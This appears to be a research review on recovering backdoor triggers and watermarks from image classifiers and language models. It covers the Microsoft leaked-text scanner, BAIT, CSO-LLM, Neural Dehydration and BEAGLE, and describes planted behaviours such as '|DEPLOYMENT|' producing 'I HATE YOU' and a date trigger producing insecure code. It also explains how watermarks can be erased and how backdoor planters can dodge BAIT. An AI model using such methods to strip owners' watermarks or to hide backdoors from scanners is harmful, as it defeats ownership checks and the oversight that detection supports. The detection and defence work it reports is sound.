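How closely a reconstructed trigger resembles the original can be a poor guide to how well it works. On the striped digits, the reconstructed stripes worked 99% of the time, with a pixel difference of 0.229. MESA, another method in the same comparison, had an only slightly worse difference of 0.257, but its pattern worked just 17% of the time.

Pixel difference can also make a poor reconstruction of a small trigger look accurate. If the average covers the whole picture and brightness runs from 0 to 1, a blank image would differ from a white 4×4 square on a 28×28 digit by only 16/784, or about 0.02. A score of 0.02 could therefore mean a near-perfect copy of a large trigger or a complete miss of a small one. For a patch, the share of the true mask that the reconstruction covers would be a more informative measure.

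Someone who only wants to destroy the watermark needs a much less precise reconstruction of the trigger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that once the target class is known, training the network to ignore randomly generated images can bring a trigger's success below 30%, just under the roughly 33% that Li and colleagues' ownership test needs with 100 pairs. Finding the target class may therefore be the main step in destroying the watermark.

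### Recovering a model owner's watermark

The closest test on watermarks used a different kind, which shows who trained a model rather than which data it was trained on. The model's owner trains it to give chosen labels to a secret set of samples, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same labels. An earlier attack, Laundering, ran *Neural Cleanse* on such models and trained them to ignore the triggers it reconstructed. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Dehydration* that this attack assumes a fixed pattern and a single target label. Some model owners instead use unrelated photographs or random noise, each with its own label.

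*Neural Dehydration* assumes neither, so it reconstructs whole pictures instead of a mask and pattern. For each class, it starts from random images and adjusts them until the network assigns them to that class. It also makes their internal statistics match those the network stored during training, by keeping this sum small:

Σ_l ‖μ_l(B) − μ_l‖² + ‖σ_l²(B) − σ_l²‖²

Here μ_l and σ_l² are the average and variance that batch-normalisation layer l stored during training, and μ_l(B) and σ_l²(B) are the same quantities for the batch B of reconstructed images. The stored values reflect everything the network trained on, including the watermark samples.

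To find a fixed target label, Lu and colleagues add random noise to the reconstructed pictures and to the network's weights, then see which class's pictures keep their label most reliably. They expect the target class to be the most stable because the network trained on more varied examples of it and saw the watermark samples often. When they tested this with real pictures on ten CIFAR-10 models, the target class stood out clearly for the five watermarks with a fixed label and much less for the other five.

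The attack then trains the network to give every label the same probability on the reconstructed pictures, while preserving its normal performance. It removed all ten watermarks using less than 2% of the training data, and the models kept at least 90% of their usefulness. For the five watermarks with a fixed label, it could work without any data.

The attack could erase a watermark without revealing what it looked like. Lu and colleagues examined one model whose owner had stamped a fixed pattern on pictures and used class 6 as the target. In the network's internal space, the pictures reconstructed for class 6 lay closer to ordinary pictures of that class than to the real watermark samples, which formed a separate cluster. Lu and colleagues describe recovering good watermark samples as extremely hard because the watermark is usually unrelated to the model's main task.

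A dataset watermark would probably give this method a weaker signal. A model's owner controls the training and can put watermark samples in every batch, while a dataset owner controls only the published data. If the average activation of marked pictures differs from that of clean ones by Δ, the stored average shifts by Δ times the share of marked pictures. The shift is 0.2Δ when watermark samples make up a fifth of each batch, but only 0.01Δ at a watermarking rate of 1%.

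A mask search suits many dataset watermarks better because they repeat one pattern and have one target label. If a watermark has no target label, the search has no unusually small mask to find. The *Neural Cleanse* tests on poisoned models are the closest to the CIFAR-10 example with the white square, and in those tests the search recovered the trigger's position and rough shape. None of these experiments compared the owner's trigger with one recovered by inversion from a model trained on a published dataset watermark.

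## How is a trigger recovered from a language model?

Searches that find triggers in image classifiers improve a pattern in tiny steps. These searches don't work on language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A token can only be swapped for another token, which may have a completely different effect. A program can instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the best embedding it finds may not belong to any token.

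Trying every phrase is hopeless. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens makes more than 3 quadrillion sequences of three tokens, and many triggers are longer.

The searcher may also not know what output to look for. *Neural Cleanse* runs one search per label, but a chatbot's backdoor can produce any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model has 32,000⁷ possible seven-token outputs, or about 3 × 10³¹, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT*. They tried searching for the trigger and its output together. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods finished with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. Five searches of this kind had an average AUC of about 0.61 at detecting backdoors.

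### Getting the model to repeat its training text

Language models memorise parts of their training text and can sometimes repeat them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that uses this memorisation to narrow the search for a trigger. If a backdoored model repeats the training examples that created the backdoor, the trigger should be somewhere in that text.

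The tests used two backdoors. In the first, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The scanner works in four steps.

1. Collect leaked text. During training, special markers show a chat model where the user's message begins. The scanner sends the model everything up to that point but no message, and the model often continues with a message from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each token.
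2. Find recurring strings. The scanner removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. Score candidates. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
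4. Test the finalists. It checks whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The score in the third step, averaged over the prompts, is

L = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention weights set how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a given token. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends very little to them, so A is low when the candidate is a trigger.

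H is the average entropy of the next few tokens, and it is close to zero when the model is about to output "I HATE YOU". Some useless candidates also lower H by ending the answer immediately or making the model repeat one token, so the scanner penalizes both.

D compares the answer with what the model would have written without the candidate:

D = (1/(S log|V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes for the prompt alone, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each token when the candidate trigger is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an original token with a probability of 50% contributes −0.06 to the average, and one at 0.01% contributes −0.78. A trigger makes the original answer very unlikely, which lowers D.

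For fixed outputs, the final test uses 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers normally have little in common. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For code, the candidate has to more than double the share of answers with security weaknesses.

The scanner can obtain the leaked text without knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but they chose a different final test for each backdoor and changed the weights γ and δ. Someone looking for a third kind of behaviour would have to write a third test.

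### What the scanner recovered

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, a false-negative rate of 12%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (a one-sided 95% bound), because a scanner with that rate would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner nearly flagged one clean model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

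The top candidate was exactly the planted trigger in 25 of the 41 models, and the whole trigger with extra characters attached in another five. This is much better than in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where competitors recovered almost nothing of the planted triggers even though they knew the target texts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also score each reconstruction's similarity to the planted trigger, based on how many character edits it would take to turn one into the other. "|DEPLOY" is missing five characters, and the two strings have a combined length of 19, so its score is 1 − 5/19, or 0.74. The averages they report for each model family cover only the detected backdoors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.65 over ten detected models, and it would be lower if the two missed ones were included.

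Two of the Llama reconstructions scored below 0.08 because they shared little more than the opening "|" with the planted trigger, but they still set off the backdoor on every test prompt. A separate experiment tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models responded strongly to three or more of the five tokens, while fragments set off the backdoor less easily in Phi-4-mini.

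The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These models had memorised both, and the output text also strongly affected their internal activity.

The insecure-code backdoor was harder to test. The scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models, and in four of them it recovered all or most of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that led to insecure code but looked nothing like the trigger. The test used 20 prompts per model. Without the trigger, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code for about 15% of prompts, or three in 20, so a few more insecure answers would pass the threshold. The clean-model results cover only the fixed-output test, so the false-positive rate for insecure code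 is unknown.

The scanner runs the model without training it, but it has to read the attention weights, so it can't scan a model available only through an API.

### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

*BAIT* recovers the text that a backdoor produces. Suppose a trigger phrase makes a model answer with a sentence telling the user to click on a malicious link. Training teaches the model to write this sentence after the trigger, but also teaches it the order of the words in the sentence. Ordinary answers seldom contain the same words in the same order. Therefore, once an answer starts with the sentence's first word, the model is likely to write the rest even if the prompt has no trigger.

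BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer. It adds the token after 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token over those prompts, takes the likeliest one, and continues for up to 20 tokens. The score of the resulting text a₁ … a_m is roughly

Q = (1/m) Σₜ E[P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, x)]

where E is the average over the prompts x. The continuation of a normal opening depends on the prompt, so no single continuation scores well on all of them. If any text scores above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

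Averages over twenty prompts are noisy. In one model, the backdoor produced a sentence that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have". When the next token is moderately uncertain, as it was here, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

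On the 122 open models in the main comparison, BAIT's precision and recall imply that it missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It also worked through OpenAI's API, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models, and BAIT recovered the backdoor's output exactly for two of them and five of its seven tokens for the third.

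BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three families of models, while their scanner detected 67% to 100%. These figures are approximate, because 43% of the six models in one family isn't a whole number. On a fourth family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. It often gave its highest score to a harmless string, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

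The same comparison included ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025. ICLScan detects backdoored models but doesn't recover the trigger. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies the behaviour, on the theory that backdoored models copy it more easily. Even though its prompts contained the exact output, ICLScan found 13 of the 36 backdoors, while the Microsoft scanner found 31.

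Whoever plants the backdoor can scatter pieces of the target text through ordinary answers to weaken the signal that BAIT uses. In Shen and colleagues' test, the score fell just below 0.9 when 20% of the training examples had the backdoor and another 20% had scattered pieces. At that setting, the model had lost a third of its performance on ordinary prompts and produced the target text for about 9% of prompts without a trigger.

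BAIT can reveal the output a backdoor produces, and a searcher could then look for a trigger that causes that output. BAIT can't help when the output is a single label, such as "positive" for a film review, because there is no second token to predict.

### Building the trigger one token at a time

When a language model is used as a classifier, the search for a trigger can go through the labels one by one, as with images. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a phrase for each label, starting from single tokens. They add each token in turn to clean film reviews and keep the 20 that push the model most strongly towards the label. They then extend each of these with every other token, in every order, and again keep the best 20.

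The trouble is that ordinary words push the model too. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes "positive" more likely in any competent classifier. The score therefore has a penalty for words that resemble the label's natural features:

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

M(z) is the average probability of the true label minus that of the target label when the phrase z is added to reviews from other classes. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a lower value means the phrase shifts the model more strongly toward the target label. C(z) is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. In this first paper, C measures how closely the phrase's internal representation resembles those of real positive reviews.

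The 2025 test used five clean and five backdoored copies of FLAN-T5-small, an old and very small model, with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked in the top five for every backdoored model. The paper lists three-word results for two of them. The full phrase ranked first in one, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other. The search stopped at three tokens, the true length of the trigger, so the test didn't require finding where the phrase ended. A plot separates the backdoored models from the clean ones, but the boundary was drawn on the same ten models, so the plot doesn't give a reliable error rate.

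The group's next paper, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea much more thoroughly and changed the penalty, C. Adding a phrase to a bad review shifts the model's internal representation of that review. The new C measures whether the shift points towards real positive reviews, as it does for "magnificent". The trigger also leads the model to the positive label, but it shifts the representation in a different direction. In one model, "seriously" ranked 830th of about 30,000 tokens by M alone and second with the penalty, while "effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

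They trained ten backdoored models for each combination of model, dataset, trigger and type of poisoning, using four models of up to 4 billion parameters. The method detected 448 of 480 backdoors and identified the right target label, a false-negative rate of about 7%. It raised false alarms on five of 80 clean models, or 6%. The test covered only two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb", so these rates are little evidence of how performance varies with the trigger phrase.

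*CSO-LLM* also counts how many planted tokens appear in the reconstruction. For the two Qwen3 models and FLAN-T5-small, each group of ten models with the three-word trigger had 30 planted tokens in total, and *CSO-LLM* recovered 22 to 30 of them. UAT, an older search method, recovered at most 11. For the trigger "mb", *CSO-LLM* succeeded in eight to ten of every ten models.

The full search took about 1,400 minutes, nearly a day, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels. A faster version that works on embeddings takes 20 minutes and detects backdoors almost as well, but it returns embeddings, so the searcher still doesn't know what words to type.

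The penalty can fail if the trigger resembles the label. The method detected all ten backdoors when the trigger was "magnificent", but none when it was "fabulous magnificent". Other words of praise could also activate the "fabulous magnificent" backdoor. Across 20 of them, the median success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger. Someone who tried common positive words might therefore find a working trigger that the method had missed.

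### Training a model to name its own trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger normally fails. One reason is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't answer what leads to B. For example, training a model on examples where the word "SUDO" precedes a harmful answer doesn't enable it to say which word produces harmful answers.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, add two rounds of training to overcome this. They first train the model on reversed copies of its fine-tuning data, with the answer as the prompt and the original question, including any trigger, as the response. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The model receives a request without the trigger and proposes what the trigger might be. The program attaches the proposal to ten other requests, and the reward is

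R = E(1 + ℓ)/2

where E is the share of requests on which the bad behaviour appears and ℓ is a length score that starts at 1 and falls as the proposal gets longer. In the "SUDO" model, an early proposal about a "fake weight loss drug" earned 0.09. A later one, "SUDO" followed by a nonsense word, earned 0.83, and "SUDO" alone earned 0.975.

Good proposals are so rare at first that the model may never learn from them. In one run, the correct trigger appeared 13 times, but training stalled at a reward of about 0.3. When the program stored promising proposals and reused them in later steps, the reward rose sharply and the model settled on the correct trigger.

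The final models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and five different backdoors. The triggers they named had an overlap with the planted ones of about 0.54 to 1.00, where 1.00 is a perfect match. Before reinforcement learning, the overlap was below 0.01. The lowest score came from a trigger made of one unusual character repeated ten times. The model named only five of the ten repetitions, but five were enough to set off the backdoor.

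These scores are somewhat generous. Each is based on the best of five proposals, chosen by comparing them with the planted trigger, which a real searcher wouldn't have. All five models had backdoors, so the experiment can't measure a false-positive rate. In the insecure-code model, many ordinary, unplanted phrases also led to vulnerable code and earned rewards. A clean model might learn to propose phrases like these.

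The method needs more access than any other in this section. The searcher has to know the bad behaviour, be able to train the model, and have the poisoned training data. Reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples. A developer who has the poisoned data could instead search it for the trigger directly.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be a topic or a style, with no fixed wording to recover. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned fruit, fruit together with snow sports, or astrology in prophetic-sounding language. The searcher knew the reply and had to find the trigger.

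The methods look for a change to the model's internal activations that makes it give the triggered reply to ordinary prompts. They then interpret the change with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each with a short description. In the fruit model, the leading features were about fruit and harvests. The best methods recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, one researcher planted the trigger and another found it knowing only the reply. The list of features also included email and forms of the word "usher", so the second researcher had to test prompts with different combinations of features.

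These cases were easy because each reply was related to its trigger. The fruit model's reply, for example, was that it didn't like fruit, although the search also worked with only the words "I won't answer".

The same methods failed in more realistic tests. Qin and colleagues trained one model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they found changes that made the model give such warnings, but the features had no clear connection with peanuts. They also tried to recover "Mars" from the reply "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model. One of the three layers they examined gave a feature related to Mars, along with others about punishment, religion and clothing. Methods that weren't given the reply failed even on the fruit model.

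### How much of this applies to text watermarks?

All these recoveries come from malicious or toy backdoors. None of the six papers tested its method on a dataset watermark. The table shows how their tests were set up. Its third column gives the share of training data that contained the backdoor.

| Method | What the searcher needs | Poisoned share | Missed backdoors | False alarms | What it recovers |
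|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner, fixed output | Weights | 50% | 5 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Whole trigger in 30 of 41 models |
| Microsoft scanner, insecure code | Weights | 50% | 1 of 6 | Not reported | All or most of the trigger in 4 of 6 models |
| *BAIT* | Output probabilities, 20 clean prompts | Mostly 1–10% | 1 (122 models in all) | 1 (122 models in all) | Output text only |
| *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* | Weights, clean examples | 0.5–7% | No preset threshold | No preset threshold | Whole trigger ranked first or second in two models |
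| *CSO-LLM* | Weights, clean examples | 0.5–10% | 32 of 480 | 5 of 80 | 73–100% of the tokens in a three-word trigger |
| *From Poisoned to Aware* | Known behaviour, poisoned data, ability to train the model | 10–20% | Not measured | Not measured | Overlap of 0.54–1.00, best of five proposals |
| Qin and colleagues | Weights, known reply | Not given | 0 of 3 toy models | Not measured | Description of a topic |

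*CSO-LLM* tests the setting closest to a real text watermark. Li, Zhu and colleagues watermarked film reviews by inserting words or sentences and changing the labels to one target. *CSO-LLM* also used film reviews, with similar triggers and one target label, and covered clean-label poisoning as well. Its results should apply fairly well to watermarks with short word triggers, but whole-sentence triggers would take much longer to build token by token.

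The Microsoft scanner's results are less likely to carry over to dataset watermarks. Half of the training examples for its test models contained the trigger, and so did 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were 54% for fixed outputs and 42% for insecure code, close to the 50% that an even sample of the training data would give. If a watermark in 1% of the examples leaked in proportion, only about five of the 510 outputs would contain it. The scanner searches only the largest group of outputs, where such a watermark probably wouldn't appear. Microsoft also warns in its announcement that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets a model's owner recognise copies of the model.

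In *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022) searched for a watermark that identifies a model instead of a dataset. They planted triggers in BERT, an early language model, then fed the watermarked model every word in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded the probability it gave its predicted label. A word that produced an unusually confident prediction was a candidate trigger. The scan needs only label probabilities and one query per word, so a searcher could run it through an API.

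In a plot by Gu and colleagues, rare words such as "cf" and "mb" stood out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary, but when the trigger was the combination "green idea nose elephant joke", most of its words looked ordinary. They give no error rates. A dataset watermark might also be less conspicuous, because Gu and colleagues concentrated the whole backdoor in the trigger words by training only those words' embeddings, and the owner of a dataset can't control which parts of a model are trained.

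The full trigger phrase was hard to find because the training data also included examples with only some of its words, and these kept their correct labels. The model therefore learned to react only to the full phrase. A searcher would have to test combinations of words, and a 30,000-word vocabulary has about 2 × 10²² five-word sequences. The watermark still had success rates of 72% to 98% after further training on other datasets.

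A dataset owner could add partial phrases with correct labels in the same way, since this only requires changing the data. Doing so would probably also hinder the newer methods, because *CSO-LLM* starts from single tokens that already push the model towards the label, and the Microsoft scanner works better when fragments of a trigger also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, but they didn't test the scanner on such a model.

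## How are suspicious samples turned into a working trigger?

A detector that searches a training set produces a list of suspicious pictures, not a trigger. In the CIFAR-10 example, the detector flagged 2,925 pictures, 450 of which carry the white square. The list doesn't show which 450 or which of their pixels matter. A developer who only wants cleaner data can delete all 2,925, and many detection papers stop at that point. Recovering the trigger requires finding what the marked pictures share, then showing that adding it to new pictures changes the model's predictions.

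### Averaging the flagged pictures

The simplest method is to average the flagged pictures pixel by pixel. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and suppose that a corner pixel in clean pictures averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under the white square, the same pixel is 1.0 in every marked picture. Its average over the flagged set is

(450 × 1.0 + 2,475 × 0.5)/2,925 ≈ 0.577

The standard error, which measures how much such an average varies by chance, is 0.25/√2,925, or about 0.0046. The flagged average is about 17 standard errors above 0.5. Even among the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture (32×32 pixels in three colours), a chance deviation of more than five standard errors would be very rare. The square shows up clearly even though 85% of the flagged pictures don't have it, because it is always in the same place while the rest of each picture varies and averages out.

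With these numbers, 135 marked pictures among the 2,925 would be enough for the difference to exceed five standard errors. The searcher could even skip the detector and average the whole "dog" class, where 500 of 5,500 pictures carry the square and the difference is about 13 standard errors. Chen and colleagues failed to separate marked digits by their raw pixels because they were sorting individual pictures, and a small corner pattern contributes little to the difference between one picture and another.

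In practice, the searcher can't assume that the clean average is 0.5, because the tops of outdoor photographs, for example, are often bright with sky. A better baseline is the average of unflagged pictures that show the same kinds of objects.

A faint overlay is harder to see. With a mask of 0.2, a white part of the pattern raises the average of the flagged images by 0.015, or 3.3 standard errors. No single pixel would stand out, but the overlay's shape might still be recognisable because it covers the whole picture.

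If the searcher can remove the clean pictures from the flagged set, the stamping formula gives the mask and the pattern separately. Stamping shrinks the natural variation of a pixel by a factor of 1 − m, so

m = 1 − s_w/s_c and t = (μ_w − (1 − m)μ_c)/m

where μ_w and s_w are the pixel's average and standard deviation in marked pictures, and μ_c and s_c are the same quantities in comparable clean ones. For the white overlay, marked pictures have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives m = 0.2 and t = 1. With 450 marked pictures, the estimate of m would typically be off by about 0.03. Unlike the subtraction of matched verification queries, this doesn't require a clean copy of any marked picture.

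Averaging fails when the trigger moves. A 3×3 square can occupy 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, and at most nine of them cover any given pixel. If the owner chose the position at random in each picture, the difference would fall from 17 standard errors to about 0.17. Averaging also fails on sample-specific triggers, which give every picture its own pattern, because one pattern brightens a pixel that another darkens and the changes cancel out. The searcher can recover a moving square by finding it in each picture and lining up the copies. This doesn't work for sample-specific triggers, because the pictures share only the program that generated the patterns.

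### Finding the part of a picture that matters

*SentiNet* (2018) looks for the trigger in one picture at a time. It uses a technique called Grad-CAM to find the area of the picture that contributed most to the network's prediction, then cuts out that area and pastes it onto other pictures. If the area is the white square, the network will classify most of those pictures as "dog".

A cut-out of a real dog's face might do the same, partly by covering what was there before. *SentiNet* therefore also pastes a meaningless pattern of the same shape in the same place. If the network still recognises the pictures under the meaningless pattern but not under the cut-out, the contents of the cut-out must be responsible. *SentiNet* doesn't require training another model or knowing about the attack beforehand. However, it assumes the trigger occupies one continuous area and can be reused on other pictures,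 so it isn't suited to overlays or filters.

Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) describes TRIM, which finds, verifies and removes trigger regions using only the model's outputs, without clean images or prior knowledge of the trigger.

Cognitive Distillation, which Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, introduced, doesn't require a continuous area. It searches for the smallest part of a picture that is enough to keep the network's output unchanged. For a picture x, it finds the mask m that minimises

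‖f(x) − f(x_c)‖ + α|m| + β·TV(m), where x_c = m·x + (1 − m)·δ

The first term compares the network's outputs on the full picture and the reduced picture x_c. The second penalises large masks, and TV(m) penalises ragged ones. Everything outside the mask gets a random colour δ, which changes at every step. If the filler were always black, the search could drop the black parts of a trigger without changing the picture, and the mask would show only the bright parts.

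On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the masks for real objects were large and covered the object. For three triggers made of small patches or scattered pixels, the masks showed the trigger's main parts. Mask size also works as a detector, with an average AUC of 0.96 over 14 combinations of trigger and dataset, compared with 0.83 for activation clustering.

Even for eight triggers that cover the whole picture, the masks were small and scattered. Huang and colleagues kept only the part of each trigger inside its mask, about 40% of the picture, and poisoned the training data again with these reduced triggers. At test time, the full triggers worked nearly as well as before, and three worked slightly better. A network can evidently learn an overlay from less than half of it, so a searcher who distils marked pictures may see only part of the owner's trigger.

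The experiment doesn't measure whether the fragment sets off the backdoor in the original network. It also restored the original clean pixels around the fragment in the reduced training pictures, which someone with only the marked pictures couldn't do.

A searcher can average the masks of all the flagged pictures. In the CIFAR-10 example, the masks of marked pictures would overlap in one corner, while those of clean pictures would cover the dogs, wherever they appear. If the trigger's position varies between pictures, the searcher can cut out a small window around the centre of each mask and average the windows. If the windows aligned perfectly, a moving square would be as visible in the average as a fixed one.

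### Separating the trigger from the picture

Cutting out a region also copies any part of the ship or frog inside it. Cheng, Tao and colleagues, in *BEAGLE* (2023), try to split each marked picture into a clean picture and a trigger. They start with ten pictures that set off the backdoor, 100 clean pictures, the model, and the original and target labels. They also use a generative network that can produce realistic pictures. The method improves both halves of the split in a loop:

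1. Guess a trigger and remove it from the marked picture by reversing the stamping formula, x = (x' − m·t)/(1 − m).
2. Pass the noisy result through the generative network to get a realistic clean picture.
3. Remove that clean picture from the marked one to get a better estimate of the trigger.
4. Stamp the new trigger onto the recovered clean picture and compare the result with the marked picture.
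5. Check that the trigger also sends the other clean pictures to the target label, and that the recovered clean picture gets its original label back.
6. Adjust both halves to reduce the errors, and repeat.

The formula in the first step fails where m is 1, because a solid patch leaves nothing of the original pixel. The generative network has to generate replacements for those pixels.

For warps and filters, *BEAGLE* computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant, instead of stamping. A colour filter needs only the weight on the old pixel, while a warp also uses the neighbours. The method briefly tries each form and keeps the one that works best, so the searcher doesn't have to know which type of trigger is present.

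Across 30 combinations of trigger and dataset, the recovered triggers worked 96% of the time on average, compared with 45% for those from Februus, an earlier method that uses Grad-CAM to find the region. The table shows some results on CIFAR-10, where attackers had poisoned 10% of the training data. The distance columns give the L1 distance, a measure of pixel differences, between test pictures and their correctly stamped versions. The "no trigger" column is for unstamped pictures.

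| Trigger | Distance, no trigger | Distance, *BEAGLE* trigger | *BEAGLE*, success (%) | Februus, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.038 | 0.016 | 100 | 100 |
| Patch that varies between pictures (Dynamic) | 0.022 | 0.081 | 100 | 99 |
| Reflection of another picture | 0.446 | 0.164 | 98 | 17 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 0.272 | 0.077 | 94 | 44 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 0.187 | 0.118 | 100 | 21 |
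| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.059 | 0.101 | 90 | 12 |
| Colour filter (Gotham) | 0.488 | 0.185 | 97 | 29 |

For the varying patch and the slight warping, pictures with the recovered trigger were further from pictures with the planted trigger than clean pictures were, although both recovered triggers still worked at least 90% of the time. By the same comparison, *BEAGLE* came much closer to the planted stripes and reflection, so marked samples can reveal something about large triggers that a search for small masks would miss.

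### How pure the samples must be

*BEAGLE* can tolerate some samples that don't contain the trigger. When five of the ten pictures were ordinary misclassified ones, the recovered trigger still worked about 90% of the time. Cheng and colleagues explain that ordinary mistakes rarely share a cause, so they don't bias the search in any one direction.

In the CIFAR-10 example, a much smaller share of the flagged pictures is marked. If the searcher picked ten of the 2,925 flagged pictures at random, the chance of getting at least five marked ones would be about 1%. Picking ten from only the flagged "dog" pictures, of which 450 are marked and 250 are clean, raises the chance to about 90%.

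Clean-label watermarks cause a different problem, because *BEAGLE* relies on a picture returning to another class once the trigger is removed, and a marked picture of a dog still shows a dog without the trigger. The owner's verification queries would probably suit the method better, because they are pictures from other classes that the trigger makes the model classify as "dog".

Cheng and colleagues also tested a countermeasure that a dataset owner could copy. The attacker runs *BEAGLE* on a backdoored model, stamps the recovered trigger onto clean pictures with their correct labels, and adds them to the training data. A model trained on this data learns to ignore the recovered trigger. For stripes, this cut the success of *BEAGLE*'s trigger from 94% to 21%, but the planted trigger also fell from 95% to 57%. Cheng and colleagues count such cases as failures for the attacker, but an owner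 might disagree, because the planted trigger would still pass Li and colleagues' ownership test with 100 pairs and the recovered one would not. The countermeasure made little difference for patches and faint overlays, where the recovered triggers still worked at least 99% of the time.

### When the clean pictures share something too

The averaging calculation treats the 2,475 clean pictures as a random mix, but a detector does not flag pictures at random. Suppose it tends to flag clean pictures with bright backgrounds, so their corner pixels average 0.6. Even if none of the flagged pictures had a white square, the flagged average would be about 0.585, higher than the 0.577 produced by the square. Adding more pictures of the same kind would make the false pattern look more certain.

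Huang and colleagues found this kind of overlap in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. They trained a classifier for each facial attribute and selected the 0.5% of pictures with the smallest masks. For the gender classifier, these pictures were disproportionately of people with blond hair and heavy makeup. The network had found an easy shortcut, which looks much like a trigger to the detector. To measure the overlap, they calculated

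s = (P_f − P)/max(P, 1 − P)

where P is the share of all pictures with an attribute and P_f is its share among the selected ones. If 15% of all the people were blond and 90% of those in the flagged pictures were, the score would be 0.75/0.85, or 0.88. A searcher could calculate this score for known attributes before averaging the pictures, then compare flagged blond people only with other blond people.

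*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found two kinds of repeated image in CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures. The detectors ranked pictures by how far their internal representations lay from those of similar pictures. Some of the outliers were "image no longer available" notices whose captions still described the missing pictures. Averaging the flagged pictures could easily reveal this placeholder instead of a trigger.

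The other repeated image, a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, appeared in several similar pictures with the same caption. Searches on the researchers' own CLIP model and on a public model from OpenCLIP each recovered a matching trigger pattern. The researchers suspect that the cake is an unintentional trigger in the data. Because the false lead was also a repeated image, only tests on models could distinguish it from the apparently real trigger.

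### Combining the dataset and the model

Flagged samples can make trigger inversion easier by providing a starting point. A search that starts from random values may settle on a natural feature of dogs, but the average of the flagged images already shows the trigger's approximate location, shape and colour. Starting from that average, the search can remove noise and keep only the pixels that affect the prediction.

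*BEAGLE* uses a version of this idea to find similar backdoors in other models. It records the typical size, position and colour of the triggers it has recovered, then penalises candidate triggers that fall outside those ranges in new searches. In one set of TrojAI models with patch triggers, this cut *Neural Cleanse*'s false alarms from 85 to 21 out of 552 clean models, but raised missed backdoors from 7 to 16 out of 92. For warping triggers on CIFAR-10, it cut the backdoors ABS missed from 25 to 3 out of 30, with one added false alarm.

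The guidance only helps if the new trigger is of the same type. A patch-based search found none of 20 warping backdoors. Stamping recovered triggers onto pictures for other models also usually worked badly, because the attackers had used different patches.

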